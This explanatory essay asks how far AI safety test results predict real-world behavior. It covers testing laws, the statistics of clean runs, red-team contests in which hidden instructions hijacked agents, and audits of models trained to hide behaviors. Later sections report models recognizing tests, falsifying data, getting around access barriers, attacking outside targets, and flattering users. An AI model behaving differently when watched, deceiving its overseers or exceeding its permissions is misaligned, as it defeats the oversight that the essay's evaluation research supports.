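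Texas law gives a company a defense if it "discovers a violation" through testing, including adversarial and red-team tests. The defense therefore gives companies a reason to look for violations, whereas they gain by not finding failures when a law makes sales depend on passing a test. The wording doesn't cover a test that finds no violation, though a company might use that result to support the law's presumption that it took reasonable care.

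Read literally, the defense doesn't require the company to fix the problem, and the law doesn't specify whether the company must find it before the attorney general does. A court may well add such conditions, since it would be odd to protect a company that found a violation and let it continue.

The law also refers to a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide to managing the risks of generative AI. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) presents substantial compliance with this guide as a defense in its own right. The statute's wording is narrower, protecting a company that discovers a violation through "an internal review process" and also substantially complies with the NIST guide or another recognized framework. On this reading, a company that follows the guide perfectly but finds no violation has no defense under this provision. The narrower reading also makes more sense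 as policy, because following a risk-management guide is even weaker evidence than a test of how a particular system behaves.

A company can use a test as a defense even if the test does not predict how the system will behave, because the court is deciding what the company did about a past violation.

### A duty to disclose in California

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million, who must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, and the incident involves certain kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological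 weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

When these developers release a new or substantially modified model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can do this in a system card. The law sets no pass mark, so developers can still release a model that did badly if they report this honestly and follow their own frameworks. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

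SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have prohibited releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to a State Assembly analysis. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient" because developers themselves have reported rising biological risks and the use of their models in cyberattacks. But Rishi Bommasani, who belongs to a Stanford group that tracks AI companies' transparency, told CalMatters (2025) that the industry badly needed transparency.

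Requiring disclosure of test results depends less on the quality of the tests than granting permission based on them does, since publishing a result doesn't commit anyone to a forecast. But readers may still treat the result as a forecast, as fund investors do with star ratings. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, yet an accurate summary of a test that found no failures can still leave readers far too confident. The law also doesn't explicitly require summaries to include the number of trials and failures, which readers would need to calculate a harm rate.

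SB 53 makes these results public, while the EU's rules send them to regulators, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports could provide data on how well the tests predict a model's later behavior, but outsiders won't be able to compare a model's test results with its later record, because the office will combine and anonymize the incidents in the annual reports it publishes from 2027.

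### Declaring the assumptions

None of these laws requires a developer to publish and defend every assumption that leads from its tests to the conclusion that a model is safe. *Declare and Justify*, a 2024 paper by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes such a requirement for tests of dangerous capabilities. In these tests, the developer lists ways a model could cause harm, designs simpler tasks that stand in for them, and tries to get the model to do those tasks. If the model fails, the developer infers that it is probably not dangerous.

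This inference needs three assumptions. The developer must have thought of all the relevant ways to cause harm. If the model can do the dangerous thing, it must also be able to do the simpler task. And the testers must have drawn out the model's full abilities. Suppose a model can't break into a practice network through a software flaw when testers ask it to. If it could have got in by tricking an employee into revealing a password, the second assumption is false and the testers have missed the danger.

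Forecasts about future models need seven assumptions, according to Barnett and Thiergart. One is that warning signs appear before the dangerous ability does, and another is that they appear early enough for developers to stop. The doubts add up quickly. If each assumption has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, then

chance that all three hold = 0.9³ ≈ 73%
chance that all seven hold = 0.9⁷ ≈ 48%

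A model may still be safe when an assumption fails, but the test no longer gives a good reason to believe it.

Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish their assumptions and the reasons for them, except where this would help attackers, and to have independent experts review them. They say development should stop if the tests reveal unacceptable danger or if the developer can't justify the assumptions. For high-risk systems, they say the assumptions should be true "with very high probability".

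Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to meet this standard for deliberate misuse, because testers can give themselves advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safeguards. They see no way at present to meet it for harm that a model causes on its own initiative, because the model might find routes to harm that no human has thought of, or deliberately do badly on the test. Applied strictly, their rule would stop work now on any model that might be capable of serious harm by itself. Whether that is a flaw depends mainly on who should bear the burden of uncertainty. They would place it on developers, which is easier to defend for an irreversible catastrophe than for ordinary failures.

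The EU's code already contains a milder version of Barnett and Thiergart's proposal. Developers must tell the AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their case that the risk is acceptable, and must explain their assumptions about how people will use the model. Their safety margin must account for several uncertainties, including the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". This comes close to requiring evidence of predictive validity, though there is little history so far. Unlike the proposal, the code does not require developers to publish all their assumptions, and a poorly justified assumption does not automatically stop a release.

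### Why regulators use imperfect tests

Barnett and Thiergart would probably still run the tests when the assumptions can't be justified, because the results are informative. They object only to using the results as proof of safety. Regulators also have reason to want results because they must often act before release, when a model has no record of use. If they wait for incidents, people will already have been harmed. The UK institute tests models even though it refuses to certify them.

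The alternatives are also crude. The EU and California both use the amount of computing in a model's training to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. This is easy to measure but is a poor guide to what a particular model will do. The experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter warned that the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations might cover hundreds of models within a few years, although the duties were meant for the most advanced ones.

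Bad results are easier to interpret than clean ones. A model that breaks into a realistic practice network is clearly able to do so, whatever else the testers overlooked, but a failure to break in may only reflect poor testing. A regulator could therefore be right to delay a model because of a bad result, even if a clean result on the same test would be too weak to justify approval. The practitioners Hardy and colleagues interviewed used benchmark scores in much the same way.

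Comparable results would also help regulators decide which models to examine first, since this requires only a ranking. But current laws do little to make results comparable. SB 53 lets each developer follow its own framework, and the EU's code requires state-of-the-art methods without prescribing a common set of tests. If two developers report different results, a regulator may not be able to tell whether one model is safer or was just given an easier test. Common tests would help, but developers would then optimize for them, as Koyejo warns, so regulators would need to keep some questions secret and replace them often.

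## How much a clean test result says about rare failures

If the bank's customers send exactly the kinds of request the developer tested, nobody changes the model, and attackers find no new tricks, then only one of the four gaps between a test and later use remains, the one due to sample size. This is the most favorable case for reading a test as a forecast, but even here a clean result can be consistent with thousands of later failures.

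### The upper bound

A model that gives a harmful answer with probability p gets through n independent trials without one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the luckier such a run would be. By convention, statisticians rule out every harm rate at which the run would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that remains is the upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the shortcut to surgeons reporting operations without complications. A surgeon who has lost none of 100 patients can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not one of 2%.

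For 520 clean prompts, the bound is 0.57%, or one harmful answer in 174. The result is therefore compatible with anywhere from zero to about 5,700 harmful answers in a million uses. For 2,100 clean trials, the size of the largest test set that Kaur examined, the bound is 0.14%, or about 1,400 in a million. That set consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, so the bound would apply to wrong choices, not harmful answers.

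A failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many clean trials to rule out. Ruling out a rate of harmful answers above one in a million takes about three million clean trials. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to ordinary software and gets three billion clean runs for a failure rate of one in a billion.

The bound is easy to calculate from n, but test results rarely include it. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), 166 of 210 safety benchmarks rely mainly or only on the share of answers that pass or fail, and benchmarks typically report such figures without confidence intervals. Kaur reviewed nine documents in which developers describe their leading models and found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials.

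### The chance that an unsafe model passes

The same formula shows how often a model with a known harm rate would slip through. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of a clean run on 520 prompts is 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59.4%. Kaur calls this the probability of false certification and calculates how many trials would push it below 5%:

| True harm rate | Chance of passing 520 prompts | Trials needed to push that chance below 5% |
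|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |

A test of 520 prompts is thus large enough to catch a model that does harm once in a hundred answers, but it would very likely miss one that does harm once in ten thousand.

The 59.4% is the chance that such a model passes, which is different from the chance that a model that passed is such a model. The second figure also depends on what the reader believed before the test. Kaur handles this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses about the harm rate:

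likelihood ratio = [(1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate)]ⁿ

The new odds of the higher rate are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near zero nearly rules out the higher rate. Kaur sets the lower rate at half the higher one because a 50% reduction is the most common claim in safety reports. For rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, 520 clean prompts give a ratio of 0.77. A reader who had thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to about 44%. For rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the ratio is 0.07, and the probability falls to about 7%.

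The ratio needed depends on the stakes. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds, the ratio must fall to 0.01. This takes 915 clean prompts when the higher rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 when it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the practical limit. If the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve the odds that the model is unsafe. For rates that low, Kaur advises the field to look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

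Rare failures also make it hard to rank models. Two models that both pass all 520 prompts get the same score, even if their true harm rates differ. Kaur calculates that if those rates were 1% and 0.5%, a test of this size would detect the difference only 22.6% of the time, and that detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. Comparing two models this way takes more prompts than showing that one model's harm rate is below 1%, which takes 299 prompts with no harmful responses.

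### A clean run against a single failure

Most people would expect one harmful answer to be stronger evidence than a clean run. Kaur finds that this is true only when harm is rare. For a test of 520 prompts, again with the lower rate at half the higher, the formulas give these shifts in the odds:

| Higher rate | After no harmful answers | After one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 times toward the lower rate | 6.8 times toward the lower rate |
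| 1 in 500 | 1.7 times toward the lower rate | 1.2 times toward the higher rate |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 times toward the lower rate | 1.5 times toward the higher rate |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 times toward the lower rate | 1.9 times toward the higher rate |

A model that gives harmful answers at a rate of 1 in 100 should give about five in 520 prompts, and one with a rate of 1 in 200 should give two or three. A run with none is unlikely at either rate but much less likely at 1 in 100, so it is strong evidence for the lower rate. At 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, a clean run is expected, so it hardly helps distinguish the two rates, while a harmful answer is almost twice as likely at the higher one. A clean run and a harmful answer are equally strong evidence about the rate when it is around 0.13%, or 1 in 750. In a larger test, this point is lower, in inverse proportion to the number of prompts.

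The finding does not justify excusing failures. In the top row, even the single harmful answer favors the safer hypothesis, because both rates predict more than one. Whenever the higher rate is above about 0.27%, a clean run gives strong reassurance and a single failure gives weaker reassurance. A clean run outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

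A failure can also show that a model is capable of a particular harm, which no clean run can rule out. If testers can reproduce a harmful answer, and their procedure would raise a false alarm only one time in 20, the odds that the model is capable of that harm rise twentyfold. A clean run barely lowers those odds, because a capable model that rarely shows the behavior would also have passed. Whether a model can produce working instructions for making a pathogen at all may matter more than how often it does.

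### Related prompts

All these figures treat each prompt as a separate trial. But people who write test sets often reword the same request several times, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. Survey statisticians correct for this with

effective sample = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the average number of prompts in a group of related ones, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always agree. If the 520 prompts come in groups of 25 and ρ is 0.1, the effective sample is

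520 / (1 + 24 × 0.1) = 520 / 3.4 ≈ 153

and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 1.9%, or some 19,000 harmful answers in a million uses. Kaur regards this as a rough approximation and recommends modeling the groups directly. In the extreme case of perfect correlation, as Miller (2024) notes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, each group counts as a single observation.

AdvBench, the source of the 520 requests, is very repetitive. *Intent Laundering* (2026) compared its prompts in pairs and found that more than 45% were near-identical to another at a strict threshold. At a looser threshold, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. This makes it hard to believe that the 520 requests are independent trials, although similar wording doesn't prove that a model's answers are correlated. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM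 Benchmarks* (2025) found the same problem in widely used benchmarks, where the effective number of prompts is smaller than the nominal count.

ρ can't be estimated from a clean run, because every result is the same. Miller's adjusted standard error, which works for ordinary scores, is exactly zero for a clean run. In simulations with grouped questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that only a Bayesian model that included the groups produced intervals of the right width. Such a model can give a sensible answer for a clean run, but its estimate of ρ has to come from earlier tests that found failures or from a deliberately pessimistic guess.

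When a test samples several answers per prompt, the share of prompts that produce a bad answer can differ from the share of answers that are bad. For Claude 2, Anthropic drew five answers to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all. In the model card, it reported flagging four prompts but not how many answers it had flagged. In one flagged case, about half the answers were bad. Kaur points out that readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that cause trouble (between 0.33% and 3.09%, at 95% confidence) but not the share of the answers users receive that would be bad.

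### Asking the same question ten thousand times

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may grant it later. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested a small Llama model up to 20 times on each prompt and found that a single try gave a different verdict from the majority for about 7.5% of prompts.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. For each request, they took the model's single most likely answer and then drew 10,000 random ones. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 random answers was harmful for 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The automated judge may have wrongly flagged some of these answers. A judge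 that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Olmo's result suggests that the judge made fewer errors than that, but counts of such rare events depend heavily on the judge's accuracy.

The same researchers found a way to estimate rare failures without waiting for them. They alter a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the altered version, and give each harmful answer a weight:

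weight = probability of the answer under the original model / its probability under the altered one

If the altered model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, 500 samples contain about 100 of them. If each is 2,000 times as likely there as in the original model, each gets a weight of 1/2,000, and the estimated harm rate for the original is 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Counting harmful answers in 500 samples from the original would probably have found none. In tests, Angell and colleagues matched the results of brute-force counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

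Kaur's pessimism about very rare harm is therefore limited to procedures that count independent trials at the model's own harm rate. But the method requires access to the model's internals, so a bank or an outside insurer usually can't use it. It can also miss failures of the original model that the altered model doesn't have.

Another approach extrapolates from near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test prompt was to produce harm, even when the sampled answer was harmless. They converted these probabilities to a logarithmic scale, fitted a straight line to the ten highest, and extended it to estimate the risk from the most dangerous prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is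 useful to a developer deciding whether to investigate further, but an insurer would find a factor of ten very wide. The forecasts also depend on which ten prompts happened to rank highest.

### Red-team tests

When an expert red-teamer tries a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the last answer, the attempts depend on one another, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires a different tester who starts again with nothing carried over from the first. Counting the attempts as a hundred separate trials in the formula for the upper bound on the failure rate would make the model look far safer than the evidence allows.

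What a failed campaign is worth depends on two rates: how often the method succeeds against unsafe models, and how often it succeeds against acceptable ones. If these are 90% and 10%, the likelihood ratio for one failed campaign is

(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.11

which shifts the odds ninefold toward safety. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the method also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, one failed campaign shifts the odds only 1.5 times, and if it succeeds equally often against both kinds, its failure is worth nothing. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and real ones are scarce. To measure the first, testers need a positive control, a model they already know to be unsafe. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their methods succeed against them.

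Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, supply something close. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or quietly favoring Russia's interests, and to deny it when asked. They then let an AI investigator question each model and make ten guesses. With ordinary chat it named the right behavior 35.5% of the time, and with the best additional tool 58%. Even if the investigator never raised a false alarm, a failed search at these success rates would shift the odds only

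1 / (1 − 0.355) ≈ 1.6 times, or 1 / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 2.4 times

toward the model's being free of the behavior. Success also varied with how the researchers had trained the models, averaging 51.3% across tools for the easiest kind and 22.2% for the hardest, and nobody knows which kind a real problem would resemble. Nor does repeating the search always help. On one set of models, the investigator using chat alone noticed a bias against AI regulation in one run out of 16, while with some other tools it did so in 15. When a method has a blind spot, its repeated failures are not independent evidence.

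Large contests bring in more people and methods. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models by hiding instructions in emails, files and web pages. They succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which helped analyze the data, stresses in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that participants hijacked every model at least once.

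The attempts were not independent, because a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results and participants could reuse what had worked elsewhere. An upper or lower bound that treated the attempts as 272,000 independent trials would be much too precise. But a contest like this has a built-in positive control. If one model had withstood everyone, the same people's success against the other 12 would have made that result good evidence of its robustness.

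Success rates from different red-team tests are hard to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that "attack success" can mean different things depending on the attacks allowed, the judge, and the number of tries. An attack that works 10% of the time succeeds at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time, so the same model looks far weaker if a tester reports the best of ten tries instead of single attempts.

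### How far to trust the calculation

As Kaur acknowledges, the paper's mathematics is elementary and easy to check. The practical conclusions depend more on the harm rates, which Kaur assumed from sparse published estimates. A test of 520 prompts is plenty if the true rate is near 1 in 100 but far too small if it is near 1 in 10,000, and a clean run can't settle which it is. The rate also depends on how testers judge the answers. If they count borderline answers as harmful, the rate goes up and a clean run becomes more informative, though about a milder kind of harm.

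Comparing just two hypotheses is another simplification, but it matters less than one might expect. If the alternative to a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 is a perfectly safe model instead of one with half that rate, the likelihood ratio for 520 clean prompts falls from 0.77 to 0.59, which is still weak evidence.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for replacing the two hypotheses with a full range of rates, each weighted by what the reader already knows. A reader who first considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would expect a harm rate of 1 in 522 after 520 clean prompts. A reader whose earlier evidence amounts to one failure in 10,000 trials would lower their estimate only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,520. The second reader learns almost nothing from the test and would be wrong to replace a well-founded estimate with the much higher upper bound.

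Upper bounds also become misleading when people add them up, a problem that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes as compounding pessimism. Suppose an AI agent's job has ten steps, and each step has passed all 520 of its own tests. Adding the ten bounds of 0.57% gives a bound of 5.7% for the whole job. But if the steps fail independently, the tests are equivalent to 520 clean runs of the whole job, and the correct bound is still 0.57%. An insurer who set a price from the sum would charge too much.

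Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of apisec, which sells automated, continuous security testing. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the paper's findings that fixed benchmarks are too weak for rare harms and that skilled attacks are more efficient. This is a reason to look closely at the assumed rates and illustrative campaigns, but it doesn't affect the formulas. Kaur also defends benchmarks against critics who consider them worthless.

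The most important assumption is that tests and use come from the same conditions. Kaur checked it by comparing the wording of two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On a scale where 1 means identical, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 to each other and less than 0.06 to the real requests. The real requests came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks may still resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this, and thinks building one is more urgent than making the existing benchmarks longer.

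## Why behavior in use can differ from behavior in tests

A larger sample tightens the upper bound on a harm rate, but the system and its users can still differ from those in the test. Users may send kinds of requests that the test didn't include, and the developer or deployer may change the system. A model may also behave differently during a test because it recognizes that it is being tested, and its developer may have picked or trained it to score well.

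### Requests the test left out

A system's harm rate is an average over different kinds of request:

harm rate in the test = Σ qᵢ × rᵢ
harm rate in use = Σ pᵢ × rᵢ

Here rᵢ is the system's harm rate on requests of kind i, qᵢ is that kind's share of the test, and pᵢ is its share of real use. If the test contains no requests of kind i, qᵢ is zero and rᵢ has no effect on the result. This is why, as Kaur points out, a clean result alone puts no limit on the harm rate in use.

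Setting an upper limit on the harm rate in use requires an assumption that links the test to use. For example, a reader could assume that no kind of request is more than K times as common in use as in the test. Each kind of request then contributes at most K times as much to the harm rate in use as to the rate in the test, so the total is also at most K times as high. If 520 test prompts produced no harmful responses and K is 10, the upper limit rises from 0.57% to 5.7%.

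Another possible assumption is that 97% of use matches the test and that nothing is known about the other 3%. In the worst case, the model does harm every time in that 3%, and the bound becomes

0.97 × 0.57% + 3% ≈ 3.6%

Most of this comes from requests the test left out, and adding more prompts of the kinds already tested would not reduce it. To make either assumption about its customers, the bank would need a record of what they ask. Kaur found that benchmark prompts barely resemble ordinary requests, which suggests that assuming a small K would often be wrong.

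People usually skip this step because the test looks similar enough to the intended use. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how far similarity can be trusted. They wrote 136 easy questions, many about pictures, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. They made three close variants of each by changing names, the order of clauses or visual details, and then put all 544 questions to 18 models six times. From the answers they estimated how often a model would get all four versions right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers:

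| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged only 85.8% when all 16 tries had to be correct. Some drop is expected because more tries give a model more chances to fail. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been random, it would have got all 16 tries right on only about 70% of questions. It did better because its errors were concentrated on the same few questions.

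Models that failed one version of a question often passed the others. A model that lacked a skill should fail all four versions of a question that needs it. Gemini 4 Carbon answered all four versions correctly 80.5% of the time, close to the 77.4% expected if its failures on different versions were unrelated. In one group of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version accounted for 78 failures, compared with 11 for the other three combined. A correct answer to one question is therefore weaker evidence that a model will answer a near copy correctly than most people would assume.

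These failure rates are much higher than users would normally see, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one leading model had got wrong. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which matters little to a bank whose assistant reads only text. But question format also affects results on text. *Measured or Real?* (2026) put 2,365 school science questions to 15 models in 32 formats, varying the wording, the order of the answer options and the number of examples in the prompt. With a single format, the reliability of a question's apparent difficulty for a model was at most 0.65, where 1 would be perfect. Averaging over all 32 formats raised it to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than chance.

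Developers can narrow the gap by drawing their tests from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test based on 54,218 past coding tasks from the company's own staff. The new model produced the last step of each task, while another model simulated the tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 tasks (0.063%), compared with 73 (0.135%) for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

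By contrast, in a test designed to provoke misconduct, Astra tried to get around a warning or an access barrier in 19% of runs. The two figures count different behavior, so their ratio means little, but the 19% is not a forecast for ordinary work. Tests can also overstate misconduct, and OpenAI warns that many of its error rates come from deliberately difficult cases. The simulation is an imperfect guide to ordinary use too, because OpenAI's engineers are not typical customers.

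Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, lists gaps in its main behavioral audit. The audit ran about 4,100 simulated investigations, mostly in English, with limited coverage of very long tasks and of models working alongside other models. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models. An insurer with Spanish-speaking customers would have reason to doubt that even those comparisons hold for its customers.

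### Changes to the system

A deployer can change a model's behavior without touching the model. OpenAI tested four models on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, with and without a written policy telling the model when to ask the user for approval. The share of runs with an unintended harmful outcome was:

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
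| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The instructions more than halved the rate for the three older models and hardly changed it for Astra. They also changed the comparison between models. Sol's rate was 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times with it. Luna did slightly worse than Sol without the policy and slightly better with it, although this may be chance. A company that replaces OpenAI's instructions with its own can't assume that either column's rates apply to its system.

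The wording of a task can matter even more. The AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that goals in the system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions, significantly influenced how often GPT-5 deceived people.

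Developers' own products come with safety instructions, so tests of a product can make the model look safer than it is without them. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. A bank that builds on the model directly would have to write its own instructions.

Better tools can reveal abilities that the first testers missed, so a low score doesn't set a limit on what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a certain type of software flaw. Another team then gave the same model better tools and procedures, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. The model's effort setting can also change the result. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 67.6% of Kelly and colleagues'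 questions correctly on all 16 tries when it reasoned at length, but only 35.3% at its low-effort setting, which a deployer might choose to save money.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can have effects just as large. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) cut an older Claude model's rate of misconduct in a set of fictional dilemmas from 22% to about 1% by training it on a small set of extra conversations. They were trying to make the model safer, but a customer who fine-tunes a model to sell more insurance has a different aim and might raise or lower the rate.

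The developer can also change the model while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT in the year after launch. The last, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

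OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off", but OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed their impressions. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

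The trial with users was a weak check, partly because of its size and partly because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to the training. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the trial, so the trial result adds little to the training result.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. The episode lasted less than a week, so retests every three months, which AIUC-1 requires, would probably have missed it. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

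OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said that it would block releases over problems with a model's behavior even when other test results are good. Deployers can protect themselves further by using a fixed version of the model where the developer offers one, testing it with their own instructions and tools, and retesting after any change. Retesting takes relatively little work because they can reuse the tests they already have. But it can miss faults those tests weren't designed to detect, as happened with GPT-4o, when none of OpenAI's existing release tests checked for sycophancy.

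### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a result misleading even if the deployer changes nothing. It also undermines the assumption about K. Test scenarios often contain signs that they are tests, such as an improbably convenient chance to commit fraud. Real requests without those signs are therefore a kind that the test left out, even if they ask for exactly the same thing.

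In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic declined to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model had often remarked that the scenarios were tests. Anthropic did not trust its behavior in them to represent what it would do in real situations. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* notes that Apollo Research gave a similar reason for being unable to assess Claude Opus 4.6 properly.

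Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment, meaning how well its aims match its developer's intentions.

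The awareness that models express is only part of the problem, because a model may also recognize a test without saying so. Suppose Astra had recognized the test in 41.1% of the 10,000 runs and behaved well in those runs only for that reason. The 17 falsifications would then have come from the other 5,890 runs, a rate of 0.29% instead of 0.17%, which is still far below Sol's 36%. But if Astra had silently recognized the test in 99% of runs, and behaved well in them only for that reason, the 17 cases would have come from just 100 runs, a rate of 17%. Nobody knows the true share, so the count alone can't rule out either possibility.

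Models seem to recognize some tests without saying so. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5's awareness of tests was significant and "not always verbalized." For Mythos 5.1, the company used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In one simulated conversation, a lonely user grew dependent on the model over many months, and the model kept pointing the user toward friends and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned a test, but the tool's output included phrases such as "a reward-model scoring example." These translations came from an early version of the model and may be inaccurate, so they are better evidence that silent awareness exists than of how common it is.

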